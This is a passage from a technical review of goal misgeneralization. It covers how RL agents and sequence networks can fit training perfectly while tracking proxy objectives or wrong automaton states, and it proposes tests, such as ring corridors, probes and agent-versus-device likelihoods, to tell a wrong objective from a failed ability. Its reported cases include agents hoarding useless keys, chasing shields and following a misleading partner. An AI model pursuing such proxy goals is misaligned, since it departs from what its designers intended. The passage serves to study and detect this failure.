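where $V^\pi(\Phi(s))$ averages over all the states and actions that occur under that representation. Suau shows that this equals

$$\big(1 - P^\pi(s, a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\big(Q^\pi(s, a) - \tilde{Q}\big),$$

where $P^\pi(s, a \mid \Phi(s))$ is the share of those occurrences that involve this state and action, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value of the rest. The more often something happens, the closer the first factor is to zero.

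His example is a version of Key2Door with locations 0 to 6. The agent starts at 2, with the key to its left and the door at the right-hand end, and can move only left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 per step. In this version the agent can see whether it has the key, but the calculation assumes that it attends only to its location. The table shows what happens when the agent moves right from location 6.

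| Probability of choosing the best action | Chance that the agent has the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-value of moving right at location 6 stays at 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't. The agent almost always has the key in these batches, so an algorithm that uses Q-values keeps making the move more likely at full strength. The rare moves without the key contribute nothing to the update. If the algorithm uses advantages instead, the routine move eventually has almost no effect, while the rare mistake produces a strong correction.

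The choice matters because each batch is a small sample that may contain no episodes in which the agent lacks the key. If the algorithm could average over every possible episode, the choice wouldn't matter, because subtracting the average leaves the exact gradient unchanged.

The last row also suggests why randomness failed in the original Key2Door. There are only two actions, so replacing 20% of an optimal agent's choices with random ones still leaves it taking the best action 90% of the time. At that rate, it would reach location 6 without the key at most about once in a thousand visits.

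Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, using either Q-values or advantages. The experiments covered the three gridworlds from the original paper: Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze, and Diversion, where an agent can see which row it is in but learns to ignore it. Each result used 10 random seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered environments, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. These results are also learning curves without stated final scores.

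The PPO agents in the original paper failed even though they used advantages. Suau suspected that this was because of a common implementation step that normalizes the advantages in each batch, which can make tiny advantages large again. As he predicted, agents trained with normalized advantages in Key2Door did poorly in the altered version. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze, the only one of the three in this study that requires memory.

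In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values settled on the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, and they largely ignored the signal after the start. Agents trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes and used the signal throughout the maze. Location doesn't reveal the signal when routes vary, so the agents trained on advantages still needed the signal to succeed in ordinary training. The advantage function may have preserved the use of memory by giving more weight to rare cases, or simply by keeping the agents from settling into two separate paths. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and says that advantages don't guarantee a representation based on the true causes of reward.

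### A different objective or a poor estimate

An agent that slides from the upper path to the lower one and continues to the purple goal might have learned a new objective, or it might have the intended objective but misjudge which goal will give a reward.

The agent's behaviour fits an order-dependent proxy better than the either-goal objective. This proxy gives 1 at either goal as long as the first step matched the signal. A reward machine can express it, and it explains both the first step and the behaviour on the ice. The either-goal objective explains the behaviour after the slide, since the purple goal is now closer, but not the first step. An agent that valued both goals equally would have no reason to let the signal decide that step, and the signal's influence on it grew during training.

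Another explanation is that the agent may still be seeking the matching goal, but its network treats being on the lower path as evidence of a purple signal, because all episodes there have been purple for a long time. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the icy maze.

The course of training somewhat supports the poor-estimate explanation. The rewards never changed, and the network used the signal near the goals at first, then stopped. The simplest explanation is that it lost a distinction that no longer affected its returns, while its objective stayed the same. This is only weak evidence, because PPO doesn't store an objective separately from its estimates. It trains one function to output action probabilities and another to predict returns, and neither has a part that could be inspected as "the goal".

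The agent's failure to go back and check the signal is compatible with either explanation. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes simulated agents in a similar maze that have the right objective but unreliable memory. When they had a 40% chance of losing their memory, they learned to spend more time observing the object they had to match, and at 70% they learned to return and check it again. But these agents had learned to act with a faulty memory, whereas the agents in the Frozen T-Maze had no ice in training and so no reason to learn to check.

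Under the behavioural definition used by Shah and colleagues, the agent's skilful walk to the wrong goal could count as goal misgeneralization even if a mistaken estimate caused it. To show that the agent pursues the order-dependent proxy, researchers would need situations in which the proxy and the mistaken estimate lead to different actions. In the slide across the ice, they lead to the same actions.

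## Whether trained networks learn the task's automaton

Researchers can check whether a network keeps track of the memory state its task depends on, even though PPO doesn't give a network a separate part they could examine to find its goal. They build a task from a known automaton, train a network on it, and compare the network's internal activity or outputs with the automaton's state after each event. If the network's activity is identical after two histories that call for different actions, it can't act correctly after both. Most such studies train networks to predict sequences, without rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about objectives.

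### Steering a hidden automaton

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied agents that learn only from rewards. Each episode is a string of symbols, which play the role of events. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with some probability (one half in the main experiments), and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees each symbol, whether the current choice is its own, and how many steps remain, but not the automaton's state. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The task needs memory only because some of the symbols are random. If the agent chose every symbol, it could memorize one accepted string and repeat it.

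In the parity task, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and an even total earns the reward. The best achievable success rate follows from working backwards. Let $V(q, r)$ be the best chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, and let $c$ be the chance that the agent controls a step. Then $V(q, 0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest, and

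$$V(q, r) = c \max_a V(\delta(q, a), r-1) + (1 - c)\,\frac{1}{|\Sigma|} \sum_{a} V(\delta(q, a), r-1),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the set of symbols and $\delta$ is the transition function. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and one step of the parity task remains. If the agent chooses the symbol, it can always make the total even, and if the environment chooses, the chance is one half. The success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from either state. Nothing the agent does earlier can improve on that, so 0.75 is the best rate for longer episodes too.

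Allchin divides the agent's success rate by the best rate any agent could achieve, so an optimal agent has a scaled reward of 1. In the parity task the best rate is 0.75, which would look mediocre without the scaling. Random play succeeds half the time, so its scaled reward is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

The agents were gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, which update an internal vector after each symbol. Allchin trained them with PPO on episodes of 4 to 32 symbols, then fitted a linear probe to each one. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the automaton's true state from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. Its recovery is

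$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the probe} - \text{accuracy of always guessing the commonest state}}{1 - \text{accuracy of always guessing the commonest state}}.$$

If the commonest state accounts for half of all cases and the probe is right in three quarters of them, recovery is 0.5.

A low score might only mean that the network was too small to hold the state. To check this, Allchin trained networks of the same kind by supervised learning, with the true state as the label. These networks predicted the state with an accuracy of 1.00 on the main test tasks, even on strings four times as long as those in training.

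### Events that merge memory states

In a permutation automaton, no event takes two different states to the same state. Allchin compares parity with a task that depends only on the last symbol. Both tasks need two states.

| Automaton | State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | even | even | odd |
| | odd | odd | even |
| Last bit | last was 0 | last was 0 | last was 1 |
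| | last was 1 | last was 0 | last was 1 |

Parity is a permutation automaton, so two histories that differ in parity still differ after any shared continuation, and a network has to carry the parity through the whole episode. In the last-bit automaton, every symbol sends both states to the same state, so a network can track the state by storing only the latest symbol.

Neither the key-and-door task nor the patrol task has a permutation automaton, because the key in the first task and A in the second each lead to $u_1$ from both $u_0$ and $u_1$. A temporal task with the permutation property would be to flip a light switch any number of times but leave it in its original position.

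Allchin generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and two or three symbols, and trained five agents on each. The state probe counted as failing on an automaton if average recovery across the five agents was below 0.5. Networks trained with supervision could represent the state almost perfectly on these automata as well.

| Type of automaton | Number | Failed the state probe | Passed, with scaled reward below 0.85 | Passed, with scaled reward of 0.85 or more |
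|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The difference between the failure rates, 83% and 40%, doesn't depend much on how one measures failure. Raising the recovery threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the share of permutation automata that failed from 75% to 87%, and permutation automata always made up most of the failures. On the first 33 automata, long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, another recurrent design, gave similar results.

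These percentages don't estimate how often agents fail on temporal tasks in general, because Allchin chose the mixture of automata. The type Allchin expected to be hardest makes up two fifths of the sample but only about 1% of the random automata that pass the same entry test. Allchin also derived seven automata from logs of real administrative processes, such as procurement and loan applications. Agents learned all seven, none of which was a permutation automaton. The probe stayed at chance on a 20-state permutation automaton that verifies barcode check digits.

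A possible reason for the difference is that random symbols hide the effect of early actions. In the parity task, one random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before it. Unless the agent's later choices respond to the symbols in between, an action affects the expected reward only if the agent controls every later step. With ten steps to go and $c = 0.5$, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. Allchin proves that, for a permutation automaton with states $Q$, the average learning signal for an action with $s$ steps after it is at most

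$$B\sqrt{|Q|}\,\big(c + (1 - c)\,\sigma\big)^s.$$

Here $B$ limits the size of the update for a single action, and $\sigma$ measures how much of the difference between states can remain after one random symbol. For parity, $\sigma$ is 0. The proof assumes that the agent's later choices ignore the intervening symbols, which is plausible early in training but false once the agent reacts to them. Allchin therefore offers the argument only as a candidate explanation.

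The training method mattered too. With a weaker algorithm than PPO, agents that had to make a binary number divisible by 3 at first did about as well as random play. Five times as much training raised their scaled reward from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe's accuracy rose with it. The same extra training did not help on parity. On the harder task of divisibility by 5, an extra symbol that revealed the state on 10% of steps raised the average scaled reward from 0.50 to 0.90.

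### High reward without the memory state

The 106 automata that failed the state probe had a median scaled reward of 0.48, and only 2 of them reached 0.85. Goal misgeneralization requires competent behaviour, and most of these agents had not learned to do the task. A designer would have noticed their low rewards before deployment. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that agents often earn high rewards on temporal tasks by tracking something other than the task's memory state.

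It also tests a different situation from the key-and-door corridor. The environment chooses about half the symbols at random, so every string can occur in training, and an agent that follows the wrong automaton will sometimes lose reward. The random symbols also keep the agent from settling into a routine that makes memory unnecessary, which happened with the agents in the Frozen T-Maze. High-reward failures were rare under these conditions, but this doesn't show how rare they would be if training left out some orderings.

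One of Allchin's calculations shows that a policy can get a high reward by remembering recent symbols instead of tracking the state. The task is divisibility by 7, each episode has eight symbols, and the agent controls 80% of steps. A policy that remembers only the last symbol can reach a scaled reward of 0.71, and one that remembers the last four can reach 0.96, compared with 0.18 for random play.

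Allchin trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on this task in six runs. All six plateaued for a time between 0.47 and 0.68. Five then peaked at about 0.95 or higher, but none stayed there, and four fell below random play. In two of the collapsed models, probes could still decode the state well above chance. Before any training on the task, a probe already decoded the state with an accuracy of 0.87, where chance was 0.14. Allchin describes this part as a feasibility check and found no case where reward was high but the state was undecodable.

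All of these results come from a preprint by one independent researcher. Apart from the barcode example, the automata have at most 11 states, and the failures depend on the algorithm and the amount of training.

### What a linear probe can show

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the state from the network's activity, but not that the network uses the state to choose actions. Allchin tested for use by editing the activity along the probe's direction for the state, then checking whether the agent's preferred action changed as predicted from the automaton. For five agents whose strings had to end in 101, the action changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the five agents, the probe-based edits did no better than random ones, although the state was decodable.

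A failed probe doesn't prove that the state is absent, because the network might encode it in a more complicated way. Allchin repeated the test with a small neural network as the probe, and 103 of the 106 failures remained. A probe might also fail because the automaton makes distinctions that good play doesn't need, but merging states that always call for the same actions didn't change any classification.

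A probe also has to be tested on histories that separate the intended machine from the proxy, because other histories can't reveal which one the agent tracks. Suppose an agent in the original corridor tracks the memory states of the any-order objective. Every history there begins with the key, so $v_0$ always occurs with $u_0$, $v_1$ with $u_1$ and $v_3$ with $u_2$. A probe for the intended machine's state would be perfectly accurate on these histories, even though the agent tracks the proxy. On the history "door, key", the agent would be in $v_3$, and the probe would output $u_2$ when the intended machine is in $u_1$.

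### How shallow transformers simulate automata

The supervised networks in Allchin's capacity check could copy an automaton directly, with one update per symbol. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, instead process all positions of a sequence in parallel, through a fixed number of layers that is usually much smaller than the number of events. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) investigated how such a network can still compute an automaton's state.

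They define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length. Such a shortcut can be completely correct. One general method treats each event as a function from memory states to memory states and combines neighbouring functions. In the key-and-door task, "key" takes the states $(u_0, u_1, u_2)$ to $(u_1, u_1, u_2)$, and "door" takes the same starting states to $(u_0, u_2, u_2)$. The combined function for "door, key" takes them to $(u_1, u_2, u_2)$, while "key, door" takes all three to $u_2$. A network can combine the functions for eight events into four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. For 100 events, it needs seven rounds.

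Some automata allow even shallower solutions. For parity, a single layer can count all the 1s at once and then check whether the count is even. Liu and colleagues prove that a large class of automata can be simulated with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the sequence's length, by breaking each automaton into counters and resettable memory units.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 events and giving the correct state after each event. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. Accuracy fell when they changed how often 1s appeared in the parity task, and when they tested sequences longer than those in training. LSTM networks remained perfect in both tests.

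The counting method would explain the errors. In a random string of 100 bits, the number of 1s nearly always lies between 35 and 65, so few training examples teach the network whether other totals are even. Accuracy was indeed lower on strings with unusual totals. The researchers didn't fully reverse-engineer the networks, so counting remains a hypothesis.

If the network is counting, it relies on a total that the two-state automaton doesn't store. The network's outputs then match the automaton's on common totals but can be wrong on rare ones. Training on more sequences of the usual kind wouldn't help much, because they would also have common totals.

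### Writing down each state

Liu and colleagues found that transformers also remained accurate outside the training distribution if they learned to write out each intermediate state, known as chain of thought, and to attend mainly to recent positions. The network takes its own output as input, so each new state can depend on the previous one, as in a recurrent network.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three tasks based on mathematical groups. Each group has 60 elements, which serve as both states and events, and each event multiplies the current state by a group element. This multiplication can always be undone, so no event merges two states, and all three tasks are permutation automata. Allchin's agents usually failed on automata of this type, but they received one reward at the end of each episode, while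 these networks received the correct state after every event.

To test for shortcuts, the researchers divided the events into subsets and mixed events from different subsets only in the test sequences. The transformer with chain of thought generalized perfectly in all three tasks, and the LSTM didn't. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the LSTM labelled each position of the input, while the transformer wrote out its states and could reread them. The researchers suggest that this difference in format explains the gap. When they had the LSTM write out its states too, it failed to learn the task.

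The result reversed on longer sequences. After training on sequences of up to 20 events, the LSTM still had perfect accuracy at 30, while the transformer's accuracy fell from 0.99 at 20 events to 0.24 at 24 and 0 at 30. A network can therefore pass one test of generalization and fail another. Zhang and colleagues also note that success on mixed events doesn't rule out every shortcut.

In the transformer's later layers, different histories that led to the same state activated almost the same neurons, and histories that led to different states activated largely separate ones. Replacing the last written state with a wrong one reduced the accuracy of the next state to 0.017. The network apparently kept its memory state in the text it had written and updated it from that text.

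### Errors behind perfect test scores

Researchers can also test a network on sequences chosen because they are likely to reveal differences from the intended automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this with Angluin's L\* algorithm, using the trained network as the teacher. They answered each membership query by running the network on the string and checking whether it accepted.

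Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can compare an automaton with a network on every string. The method divides the network's possible internal vectors into regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a rough second automaton. If this automaton and the one L\* proposed disagree on a string, the method checks how the network classifies that string. Either the proposed automaton is wrong, or the regions are too coarse and the method splits one of them.

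For each of seven standard benchmark languages, the extracted automaton matched the intended one exactly, but other networks had learned something else. One LSTM classified simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within a few seconds, the extraction method found that this network accepted "5x.nem", which lacks an @ sign and has an invalid ending. A second network, trained to recognize balanced parentheses, correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings but accepted an unbalanced string with deep nesting. Random sampling found neither error in the time allowed.

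The email network didn't seem to follow a simple alternative rule. After almost three minutes, L\* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the Myhill-Nerode theorem to design tests for networks that predict the next item in a sequence. A compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. A distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

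Checking only the next item can miss large errors. In the paper's example, players drop disks into seven columns and may choose any column that isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that ignores the history and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. The check can expose this model only on histories that fill a column.

The main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route between pairs of intersections: shortest paths, shortest paths with random variations in street length, and random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million combinations. All scores in the table range from 0 to 1.

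| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location decoded by linear probe | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Valid routes with no detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Varied shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To create detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always one that left a valid route to the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of the shortest-path network's routes that were valid fell to 69%. The random-walk network's share was still 97% when they replaced half its turns.

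A linear probe could identify the current intersection in over 90% of cases for all three networks, yet two of them failed after small detours. The difference between the networks fits the idea that they need to train on varied histories, although the random-walk network also had more parameters and far more training data than the shortest-path one. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when they forced it to make unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games made almost no illegal moves.

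*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), tests which distinctions a network uses when it learns something new. The researchers assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each state and fine-tune the network on a few labelled histories, then repeat this many times with different labels. If the network relies on the true state, its predictions for two histories should always agree when the histories lead to the same state, and should often differ when they don't. An ordinary probe can't show which kind of state the network uses, because several kinds may be decodable from the same network.

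In Othello, the networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board. Two different boards can allow the same next moves but lead to different games later. A network that treats such boards alike can predict legal next moves well but lose information that another task would need.

### From predictions to objectives

Two agents can track the memory state perfectly and have different objectives. Rewarding an even number of 1s requires the same two memory states as rewarding an odd number, so an agent that tracks parity without error could pursue either. In the key-and-door task, an agent that tracks the intended machine could aim for $u_2$ or collect the key and avoid the door. A probe for the state would give the same result in both cases.

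An error in tracking also doesn't show that a network has a different objective. After a detour, the taxi networks produced directions that no driver could follow. Efficient routes to some other destination would have been better evidence of a substitute goal. The researchers also couldn't find a small automaton that matched the email network's mistakes. A network pursuing a finite-memory proxy should behave in a more orderly way, such as by walking straight to the door without the key.

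The prediction studies support one premise of the argument about proxies, that a network can fit its training sequences almost perfectly and still differ from the intended automaton on others. They also show that the differences depend on the architecture and on which histories training includes. The Othello result suggests a bias towards keeping only the distinctions that matter for the next prediction. In the original corridor, a similar bias could merge the empty history with "key", which produces the door-alone proxy. But the Othello networks learned to predict moves, and Vafa and colleagues didn't test whether agents trained on rewards have the same bias.

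## Wrong objective or failed ability

An agent that walks to the door without the key may be pursuing the door-alone objective, or it may only be repeating moves that worked in training. The argument about order-dependent proxies applies only if the trained agent pursues an objective, so researchers need a way to tell the two cases apart.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. An observer can treat the system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which acts to maximize some function in its environment. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. A strong Go program is easier to predict as an agent that tries to win than from its long list of weights. A thermostat is a borderline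 case, since the device description ("if it's too cold, start heating") and the agent description ("keep the temperature near the setting") are about equally simple.

Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. For a trajectory $\tau$, they define

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

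Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ are prior weights on the candidate rewards $R$ and the candidate devices $d$. The term $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent optimizing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that the device $d$ would. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there.

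They checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths that followed simple rules instead of paths from trained networks. Each candidate reward gave 1 for reaching one particular cell, and each device reacted only to the type of cell in front of it. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation, and the last column assumes even odds at the start.

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
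|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies all four correctly. But Langosco and colleagues note that useful priors are generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They proposed a plausible objective for their trained agents and compared it with the agents' behaviour. Even a single agent may not have a consistent objective. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran straight through a passable end wall in all 114 cases, although its value estimates were highest just before the wall.

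### Giving the candidate objectives memory

The candidates in this definition are all Markov rewards. Orseau and colleagues allow rewards that depend on the whole history, and one of their examples shows that the choice of candidates can matter. A simulated system headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. The negative log probability of its path, where lower means a better fit, was 92.1 for agents with one fixed goal, 64.5 for devices and 30.3 for agents that could switch goals. The path therefore looks mechanical unless the candidates include agents that can switch goals.

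An order-dependent objective makes a more specific prediction than a general willingness to switch, because it also determines when the agent should change direction. In the original corridor, an any-order agent that starts in cell 4 goes right to the door and then left three times to the key. An objective of reaching one fixed cell can explain at most three of these four moves. To allow for mistakes, both papers average over all possible error rates. If each position has two available moves and exactly one is best, the probability of a sequence of $T$ moves with $T_+$ best ones is

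$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T_+}}.$$

The any-order objective explains all 20 moves over five such episodes, which gives a probability of 1/21. The best fixed-cell objective explains 15, and its probability is smaller by a factor of $\binom{20}{5} = 15{,}504$.

The comparison is fair only if devices can have memory too. In any one corridor, a table with 6 × 4 = 24 entries, one for each combination of cell and memory state, can reproduce the any-order agent's behaviour exactly. The agent description has an advantage when the layout changes, because a single four-state objective predicts the best routes for all 30 ways to put the key and the door in different cells.

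### Ability to do the intended task

Shah and colleagues use a definition without priors or mixtures. In the test setting, the model must be capable of the intended task, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that task and consistent with some other goal. A model is capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a little further training, would make it do the task well. Shah and colleagues call this definition of capability provisional. For their examples, they also require a non-trivial task on which the model scores nearly as well as possible.

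These goals can already depend on history, because the definition refers to tasks, not Markov rewards. But the capability condition is harder to meet when a task needs memory. In the original corridor, an agent starting in cell 4 has to go left to fetch the key, then right from the same cell on its way back. No amount of tuning would make a network do this reliably if it observes only its current cell and retains nothing from earlier steps. If this network goes straight to the door, it can satisfy the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues would classify it as a failure of ability.

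The two failures can also have a common cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that propose targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that correcting false estimates reduces both failures, because an agent must understand its own abilities to judge a target, and an agent that judges targets better is less likely to favour a bad one. Fixing the problem therefore doesn't prove which failure was present.

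### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Allowing rewards to depend on the whole history invites a triviality objection. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, which assigns an action to each history $h$ of observations and actions, and define

$$R_\pi(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every deterministic policy is the best one for some reward, such as one that gives the maximum at each step for the action the policy takes and less for any other action. Under such a reward, the agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down was perfectly pursuing a reward for getting stuck. If such rewards count as objectives, any failure of ability can be redescribed as a wrong objective.

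Restricting the candidates to Markov rewards helps only partly, because the same construction works for any policy that depends only on the current state. Orseau and colleagues raise a related worry in their own framework, that "everything may look like an agent". An agent's description can be short because it states only the goal and leaves the planning to a general method, while a device's description has to include its whole rule. They suggest penalizing goals more heavily, for instance with a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$ for a goal with an $\ell$-bit description.

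Limiting the number of memory states rules out many of the contrived objectives. Suppose there are two events and each reward is 0 or 1. For each combination of memory state and event, an $m$-state machine has $m$ possible next states and two possible rewards. This gives $(2m)^{2m}$ machines, or 46,656 for three memory states. An unrestricted objective could reward the 62 non-empty histories of up to five events in $2^{62}$ ways, about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. Three-state machines can produce fewer than one in ten trillion of these patterns, so finding a small machine that fits a long record is informative.

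Limiting memory isn't enough, because a reward for each individual move may need no memory. The objectives must also be about the key and the door rather than moves. This excludes a reward for getting stuck, but a reward that is always 0 still makes every behaviour optimal, so the objective must also make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives.

These restrictions leave several arbitrary choices. If a designer labels "moves left in cell 4" as an event, a reward for that move is allowed again. The number of memory states also depends on convention. The any-order objective needs four if the episode continues after the reward and three if it ends there, so a limit of three excludes it in the first case and includes it in the second. The weights are also a choice. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes giving all goals equal weight or using $2^{-\lambda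 \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the goal's description in bits and $\lambda$ is a constant. A goal that takes 10 more bits to describe than another has a weight 1,024 times smaller when $\lambda = 1$, but only 2 times smaller when $\lambda = 0.1$.

More evidence can outweigh such choices, but only when the candidates predict different behaviour. If the prior is spread evenly over all $8^8$ four-state machines, about 16.8 million, the any-order machine starts at a disadvantage of at most 2.8 million to one against a fixed-cell objective with a prior weight of 1/6. Eight episodes from cell 4 are enough to overcome this, because $\binom{32}{8}$ is about 10.5 million.

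Predicting new behaviour is a better safeguard than any particular limit. The contrived reward $R_\pi$ can't predict what an agent will do after a new history, because writing the reward requires already knowing the policy there. A small machine that researchers chose beforehand makes a prediction that can be wrong. Brown and Young checked their object-preference scores this way, on pairs they had held out from the fitting.

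### Efficient routes in new corridors

If an agent trained in the original corridor has the any-order objective, it should go to the key first from cell 3 but to the door first from cell 4. An agent that had memorized "go right until the wall, then turn back" would go right first from both cells.

A slightly better rule, "go to the nearest object you haven't visited", gives the correct route from both. As with the thermostat, the rule and the objective are about equally simple. Researchers could tell them apart by making the last step one-way, so that the agent can enter cell 5 but can't leave. Starting from cell 4, an agent following the rule would get trapped at the door, while an agent planning for the any-order objective would fetch the key first. The test would be fair only if the agent had learned in training how one-way steps work.

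The key-first objective is harder to test, because an agent that has reached the door too early can look incapable. A better test gives it a chance to avoid the door. Join the ends of the corridor to make a ring, with cell 5 next to cell 0, and put the door in cell 2 and the key in cell 3. An agent that knows the layout and starts in cell 1 then has a different best route for each objective:

| Objective | Best route | Steps |
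|---|---|---|
| Intended task | past the door to the key, then back to the door | 3 |
| Any order | past the door to the key | 2 |
| Door alone | to the door | 1 |
| Key first | the long way round to the key, then to the door | 5 |

The five-step detour would be good evidence for the key-first objective, since the agent would pass up a shorter route that completes the intended task. An agent with this objective should also reverse direction in a mirror image of the ring, which an agent that habitually turns left would not do. For the agent to meet Shah and colleagues' capability condition, a little training in the ring should be enough to teach it the three-step route.

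### Surplus keys and vanished monsters

In the keys-and-chests experiment, an agent trained where keys were scarce collected surplus keys in the test mazes. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent's average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but Langosco and colleagues don't report how often it detoured for useless keys.

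The detours alone are fairly weak evidence of a wrong objective. Training used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of opening the last chest by only about 5%. But the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory, leaving the remaining chests unopened. This suggests a strong attraction to keys, but the agent was also mistaken about what it could reach.

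The mazes were newly generated, so the agent had to find routes it hadn't memorized, as the corridor test requires. But its network had no memory, and collecting keys doesn't depend on their order. The test changed the number of objects but kept the rule that a key must come before a chest. The experiment supports the claim that the agent learned a simple proxy, collecting keys, but doesn't test whether it learned one that depends on order.

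In Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld, short training episodes included little of the time after the monsters were gone. The 14 × 14 grid started with five monsters, five shields and five apples, and a collision between the agent and a monster destroyed the monster and one of the agent's shields. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with 10 random seeds for each length. They excluded the best and worst seeds for each length and tested each of the other eight for 100 episodes of 200 steps.

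The agents from 100-step and 200-step training behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, whereas the agents from 25-step training kept seeking shields.

The longer-trained agents show that networks of this design can learn to stop seeking shields. Shah and colleagues' own condition requires that quick tuning could teach a 25-step agent to do the same, but they didn't report whether it would. They place the 25-step agents' goal between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters remain. Such a mixture is weaker evidence of a wrong objective than efficient pursuit of a single objective would be. The agent could also see whether any monsters remained, so neither the intended strategy nor this proxy needed memory.

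### Following a misleading partner

The task of visiting coloured spheres comes closest to the corridor test. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues set the original task in a simulated landscape in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The correct order was a cycle, which the agent could follow in either direction. For five spheres, a reward machine needs only 16 memory states to record the latest sphere and the direction, if the agent has chosen one.

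The expert sometimes disappeared during training, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. In 1,000 test trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had demonstrated. Shah and colleagues paired the agent with the bot that followed a wrong order. Across 100 random seeds in worlds with five spheres, the agent scored far below a random policy.

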